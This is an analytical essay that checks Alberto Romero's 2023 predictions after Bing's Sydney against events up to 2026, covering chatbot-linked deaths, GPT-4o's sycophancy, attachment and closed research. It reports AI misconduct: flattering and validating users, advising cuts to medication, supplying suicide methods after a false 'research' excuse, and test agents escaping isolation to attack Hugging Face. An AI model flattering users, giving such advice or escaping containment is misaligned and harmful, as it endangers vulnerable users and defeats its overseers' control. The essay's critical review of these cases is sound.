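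80,000 Hours noted that Bing Chat could not tell people anything harmful that they couldn't easily find online. This is a good reply to the word "most" in Romero's title, but it does not answer his main worry, because somebody who trusts or loves a chatbot may act on advice that contains no secret information.

The Indian test is also some evidence against the expectation that companies will take more care when more is at stake. The joint board existed to judge powerful new models, and Microsoft tested one on the public without its approval. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher and the brother of the 80,000 Hours author, called the incident "kind of completely ignored", according to Madhyamam Online. 80,000 Hours had itself thought that companies in a race might release systems too early, and that this would be especially worrying if one of them had unknowingly built something dangerous.

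Thompson is a clearer exception to the agreement that Romero described. He accepted that Sydney was a poor fit for a search engine, but he wanted "Sydney unleashed" and expected some company to sell it eventually. Even when the chatbot told him that he was not a good person, he found it "an incredible experience".

The users who wanted Sydney back were not among Romero's groups of experts, so they do not refute him. They also disliked Microsoft's repair, but they thought it had taken away the best part of the product, while he thought it had covered up a deep problem. Matsakis saw no need for companies to withdraw misbehaving chatbots or censor most of their odd replies, as long as the companies were open about the flaws. The agreement covered the timing of the release, but not how serious the failure was or what Microsoft should have done next.

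### Unforeseeable, or a handbook mistake

In Part 3, Romero wrote that Sydney's behavior was unpredictable and that the possible consequences were obvious only in hindsight. In the later essay, he called the release a "handbook mistake", one that any standard guide would warn against. It seems unfair to blame Microsoft for not foreseeing something unforeseeable.

The two judgments are compatible if one is about the specific behavior and the other is about misbehavior in general. Anyone could expect a new chatbot to misbehave in some way, even if hardly anyone could have guessed that a search engine would tell a columnist he did not love his wife. If nobody can predict how a chatbot will misbehave, that is a reason to test it longer and give fewer people access. Romero came close to this argument in Part 3, where he wrote that more surprises were easy to predict if companies carried on in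 the same way. Microsoft had already learned this lesson from Tay. Scott said on a podcast in February 2023 that the company afterward "had to go solve all of these problems" to avoid similar mistakes.

The complaints of 2022 make the hostility itself look more foreseeable, at least for Microsoft, which could have learned of it by reading its own forum and investigating. Romero didn't know about the complaints when he wrote Part 3, so his surprise was reasonable.

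A few complaints on a forum cannot show how often the chatbot behaved this way, and if an older model had written the replies, Microsoft could have hoped that the new one would do better. Microsoft admitted in 2026 that it had tested GPT-4 in India, which makes that excuse much weaker. Even if the insults came from an older model, they were a reason to check the new one for the same fault before launch, so "handbook mistake" is a fair description of what Microsoft did.

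## How his forecasts fared from 2023 to 2026

Romero made most of his forecasts in the third part of his series in The Algorithmic Bridge. He gave no dates and few details, so some of the forecasts cannot be scored. For example, he expected large-scale disinformation campaigns but did not say how large they would be or what effect they would have. His forecasts about deaths, attachment to chatbots and secrecy in research are specific enough to compare with what happened.

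### Deaths after a chatbot's advice

Romero, following Marcus, predicted that "someone will die and it'll be traceable to bad advice from a chatbot." Marcus had suggested that the first such death might come in 2023. That March, about a month after Romero's article, a Belgian widow alleged that her husband had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai.

The later case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, is closer to Romero's wording. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Wan's family sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT coached her in reducing her epilepsy medication and that she then died of a seizure. By 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with the chatbot, which she regarded as a friend. She also wanted to lower her dose of an antidepressant.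 When she asked ChatGPT whether they could cut the pills without telling her doctor, it replied "yes, you can absolutely do that" and called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told The New York Times that they had never heard of the term.

If those messages are accurate, the advice about the antidepressant was plainly bad, but the family attributes her death to the coaching on her epilepsy medication. That is harder to prove because Wan had been having seizures almost daily since about 2021, before she used ChatGPT. A court would have to decide whether a lower dose of the epilepsy medication caused the fatal seizure.

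The parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19, also allege that ChatGPT told him to take a lethal combination of drugs, according to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). He had used the chatbot as a search engine since high school, and once assured his mother that it "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet. In launch week, Romero had warned that people would carry their trust in search engines over to chatbots, as Nelson did by his parents' account.

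Other cases involve encouragement more than advice. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in them. In Connecticut that August, a man with persecutory delusions killed his mother and then himself. ChatGPT had apparently agreed that his suspicions of her were justified.

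An inquest in England into the death of Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old who died in May 2025, provides better evidence than any of these complaints. The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT for ‘most successful’ way* (2026) reported that a police investigator told the court the boy had asked ChatGPT about ways to kill himself hours before he did so. The chatbot is built to refer people to helplines, but it answered him after he said he was asking for research. Neither the investigator nor the coroner was suing OpenAI, and both had read the conversation. Their evidence shows how easily he got past the chatbot's safeguards, but not that ChatGPT made him want to die. The court also heard that a culture of bullying at his former school had contributed to his mental health problems.

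State governments have since taken up the issue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of a kind of false advertising, for claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states' examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with suicide and violence. The eight states share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so these are not eight independent investigations.

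OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A group of 42 attorneys general had also subpoenaed the company in June, but Tom's Hardware reporter Uko described the subpoena as information-gathering, not a finding of wrongdoing.

Romero's forecast has very probably come true, although courts have yet to test the lawsuits' allegations. It was also a fairly safe forecast. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users by April 2025, and among so many people some would die after talking to a chatbot even if chatbots did no harm. The cases therefore cannot show how much chatbots raise the risk, or whether they also prevent some deaths.

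### The flattering GPT-4o

Romero also predicted that if companies carried on in the same way, "we'll see much more of this." Copilot's hostile replies in 2024 are one example, but users had deliberately provoked them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that misbehaved without provocation, by being much too nice to ordinary users.

The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had put into ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated several times since. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one test, reported in DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger,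 and ChatGPT supplied them.

By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough complaints that it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI traced the problem to its tuning, which scores the model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. In this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

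Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from the buttons gives them 5 and 9. If each signal counts for half, the frank answer gets 6.5 points and the flattering one 7.5, so training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody intended it. With these scores, the flattering answer wins whenever the buttons count for more than a third. OpenAI did not give the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also thought that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

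OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the good results from the automated tests and the user trial. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it later wrote. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, considered overriding the testers the biggest mistake. He was also surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on the thumbs-up data before, since it had been collecting it for a couple of years.

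OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to hold back releases with personality problems, even when the measurements looked good. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Romero's worries in February 2023 had centered on advice.

### Romero's reading of the flattery

Romero (2025) concluded in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells* that the flattery was partly intentional and partly accidental. He published this explanation on 29 April, three days before OpenAI released its full account.

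He thought the intentional part was commercial. OpenAI already had an enormous number of users and now needed to keep them. He believed most people want admiration that passes for honesty and object only when they notice the flattery, so OpenAI's mistake was making it too obvious. He suspected that the company was after the market for AI companions, where Character.AI had held teenagers' attention far better than ChatGPT could.

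Romero cited the system prompt as evidence that the behavior was an accident. The old prompt instructed ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe", while the corrected one instructed it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Romero saw no instruction in the old wording to give so much praise, so he judged the behavior "an inscrutable result of a combination of factors".

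OpenAI's account supports his view that the problem was accidental. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but combining them caused trouble. The result was easier to explain than he thought, though, because OpenAI could name a likely mechanism within a week.

The evidence of intent is weaker. Romero quoted Parakhin, who had run Bing during the Sydney affair, as saying that chatbots have to be trained to flatter somewhat because people take honest opinions of themselves as insults. From this Romero inferred that OpenAI had told its raters to reward flattery. But Parakhin had worked for Microsoft, and his general remark about users does not show what OpenAI told its raters. OpenAI's choice to train on users' approval is better evidence, though for a milder claim, that the company was trying to please people and went too far.

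Romero also described the retreat as part of OpenAI's "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing a product, watching the response and adjusting. This repeated his ship-then-fix argument from 2023, except that in 2025 he blamed OpenAI's wish to keep its users instead of Microsoft's race with Google.

Sydney's hostility probably came from too little tuning, whereas the flattery came from the tuning itself. Hostility also drives customers away, so Microsoft had every reason to remove it once people complained. Flattery pleases the people it may be harming, and they press thumbs-up. Their approval helped cause the fault and then helped hide it from OpenAI's testers. This is a stronger objection to releasing early and fixing faults later than any Romero had in 2023, because that approach relies on users to find the faults.

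Still, users did find the fault, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, though it is unclear how much of the problem that fixed. Romero recalled that people on X had been noticing ChatGPT's flattery for about ten days, which suggests that some of it predated the update. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that two legal groups filed seven suits in November 2025, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". If those warnings existed, going back to an earlier GPT-4o left part of the problem in place.

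Romero does not seem to have compared the two episodes at any length. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Sitemap* (2025) lists his essays from that year up to September, and none of the titles mentions Sydney or Bing. He kept the view he formed in 2023 that nobody understands these systems well. In *85 Things I've Learned About AI*, Romero (2025) wrote that even the best researchers do not know their models well enough to be certain what the models can and cannot do.

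### Attachment and belief in sentience

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) found in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the removal was the biggest single complaint among users questioning OpenAI's staff on Reddit. One user quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Is Bringing Back 4o* wrote, "Now it's just gone, feels like someone died." OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers a day later. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small study of such users, quotes one who cried and laughed when GPT-4o returned and then stubbornly compared its replies with GPT-5's.

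Romero had forecast an AI empathy crisis in which people would love chatbots and suffer over them, and these users did both. Users had reacted the same way when Microsoft restricted Sydney, but unlike Microsoft, OpenAI gave in. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that people can become strongly attached to a chatbot without being deluded about it. Thompson had formed such an attachment after two hours with Sydney.

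Some users complained for reasons other than grief. GPT-5 was several models, with software deciding which one answered, and Fortune (2025) reported that many users disliked having no control over the choice. The mourners may also have been few. The headline of one of Romero's own essays that month put the number who begged for GPT-4o's return at "hundreds". In February 2026, when OpenAI was about to retire the model for good, a podcast host interviewing Altman said that thousands of messages about it were coming in. Fortune (2026) nevertheless called GPT-4o's defenders a small group. Altman said on the podcast that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and that people now had to worry about them more.

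Romero's forecast that people would believe "in mass" that AIs are sentient can only be tested with a survey, because protests leave out believers who don't protest. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak et al., 2025) reports a survey of adults in the United States. In 2023, one in five already thought that some AI systems were sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. One in five is tens of millions of people, so on numbers alone Romero was right almost at once.

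Agreeing with a survey statement is very different from risking one's job, as Lemoine did at Google over LaMDA. People can also support rights for a sentient AI without believing that one exists. Romero's extreme case was a movement for AI rights that clashes with human welfare, and users who wanted a favorite product back do not amount to such a movement. People have become attached to AI roughly as he described, though he never specified how much attachment would count as a crisis.

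### Closed research and open models

Romero expected companies to publish less of their research, and they soon did. The technical report for GPT-4, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and training method.

He also wrote that "we may not see an open-source success like Stable Diffusion again," referring to the image generator that Stability AI had let anyone download in 2022. He thought new companies were doomed if they could not build on the research of richer ones. Both forecasts have failed, the first badly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best downloadable American model, from Amazon, was about six months behind.

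Neither Moonshot, which makes Kimi, nor DeepSeek existed when Romero wrote Part 3. Both are Chinese companies with downloadable models, and Romero announced DeepSeek's "victory over American AI companies" in a 2025 headline. OpenAI, which he had listed among the smaller startups, became the company that Google and Meta had to catch up with, though it had a lot of Microsoft's money.

His worry is still partly justified. Anyone can run and alter a downloadable model, but its makers need not reveal how they trained it, so open models have not brought back open research. Raschka's comparison also covers only the closed models that companies sell, and the leading companies keep stronger ones to themselves.

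Romero also feared that secrecy would stop outsiders from discovering a badly designed product "before it's too late". He was wrong about faults that users can see, since people noticed Sydney's hostility and GPT-4o's flattery within days. But Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India remained in dispute for more than three years.

### Whether companies know when to stop

Among the foreseeable risks, Romero most feared that companies would not know when to stop once the harm to everyone else exceeded their own gains. He posed this as a question, so it cannot be judged right or wrong as a forecast, but events in 2026 are relevant to it.

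In July, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves), the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Fifteen states later demanded an explanation. They contend that the model lacked adequate safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

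OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains such models without a live connection and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is better than Romero might have expected from a company in a race. But OpenAI paused for eleven days to repair its containment after an incident, and it decided for itself when to resume. It has not yet shown that it would give up a profitable model for the sake of other people.

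Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some want training to stop, while others think the problems can be fixed. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back.

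Romero's argument did not account for holding a model back, which is the opposite of shipping it and fixing it later. Holding a model back does not remove the danger, as Anthropic pointed out. A test harmed Hugging Face even though no customer had used the product. In 2023 Scott had defended early release by saying that Sydney's behavior could not have been discovered in a lab. By 2026 the most alarming behavior was appearing first in labs and then spreading outside them.

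### What would count as unfixable

Romero's last and boldest forecast was "We'll find something we didn't want to find and it'll be unfixable." He said this might not happen with ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Bard, but insisted that it would happen.

He did not define the word. If it covers any irreversible harm, a single death would fulfill the forecast, which would then add nothing to his forecast about bad advice. A more useful test is whether developers know of a serious fault, have tried to remove it, and can neither fix nor withdraw the system. Sydney does not meet this test because Microsoft could restrict the chatbot and later retire the setting that still reached the old model. The flattering GPT-4o does not meet it either, since OpenAI replaced it in about a day.

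Jailbreaks are closer to what Romero forecast. Companies have been patching them since 2022 without eliminating them, and Luca Walker needed only a false excuse to get past a chatbot's safeguards. But a company could withdraw a chatbot that people keep jailbreaking, so the fault persists partly because companies think the product is worth the risks.

A downloadable model can't be withdrawn, because nobody can recall the copies. The imitation of Sydney that a user made with Meta's Llama is a harmless example of something no company can now delete. A dangerous ability in such a model would fully meet the test. Closed models are much easier to withdraw, which is awkward for Romero because he regretted the decline of open AI in the same article.

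The employees who want training to stop may believe that their companies have already found something of the kind. Their colleagues disagree, and the models are still inside the companies, where someone can switch them off. On the public evidence, the forecast had not come true by December 2026, but it cannot fail because it has no deadline. Romero seems to have recognized the general problem. In *20 Predictions for AI in 2026*, Romero (2025) promised to be more specific so that readers could "better hold me accountable".
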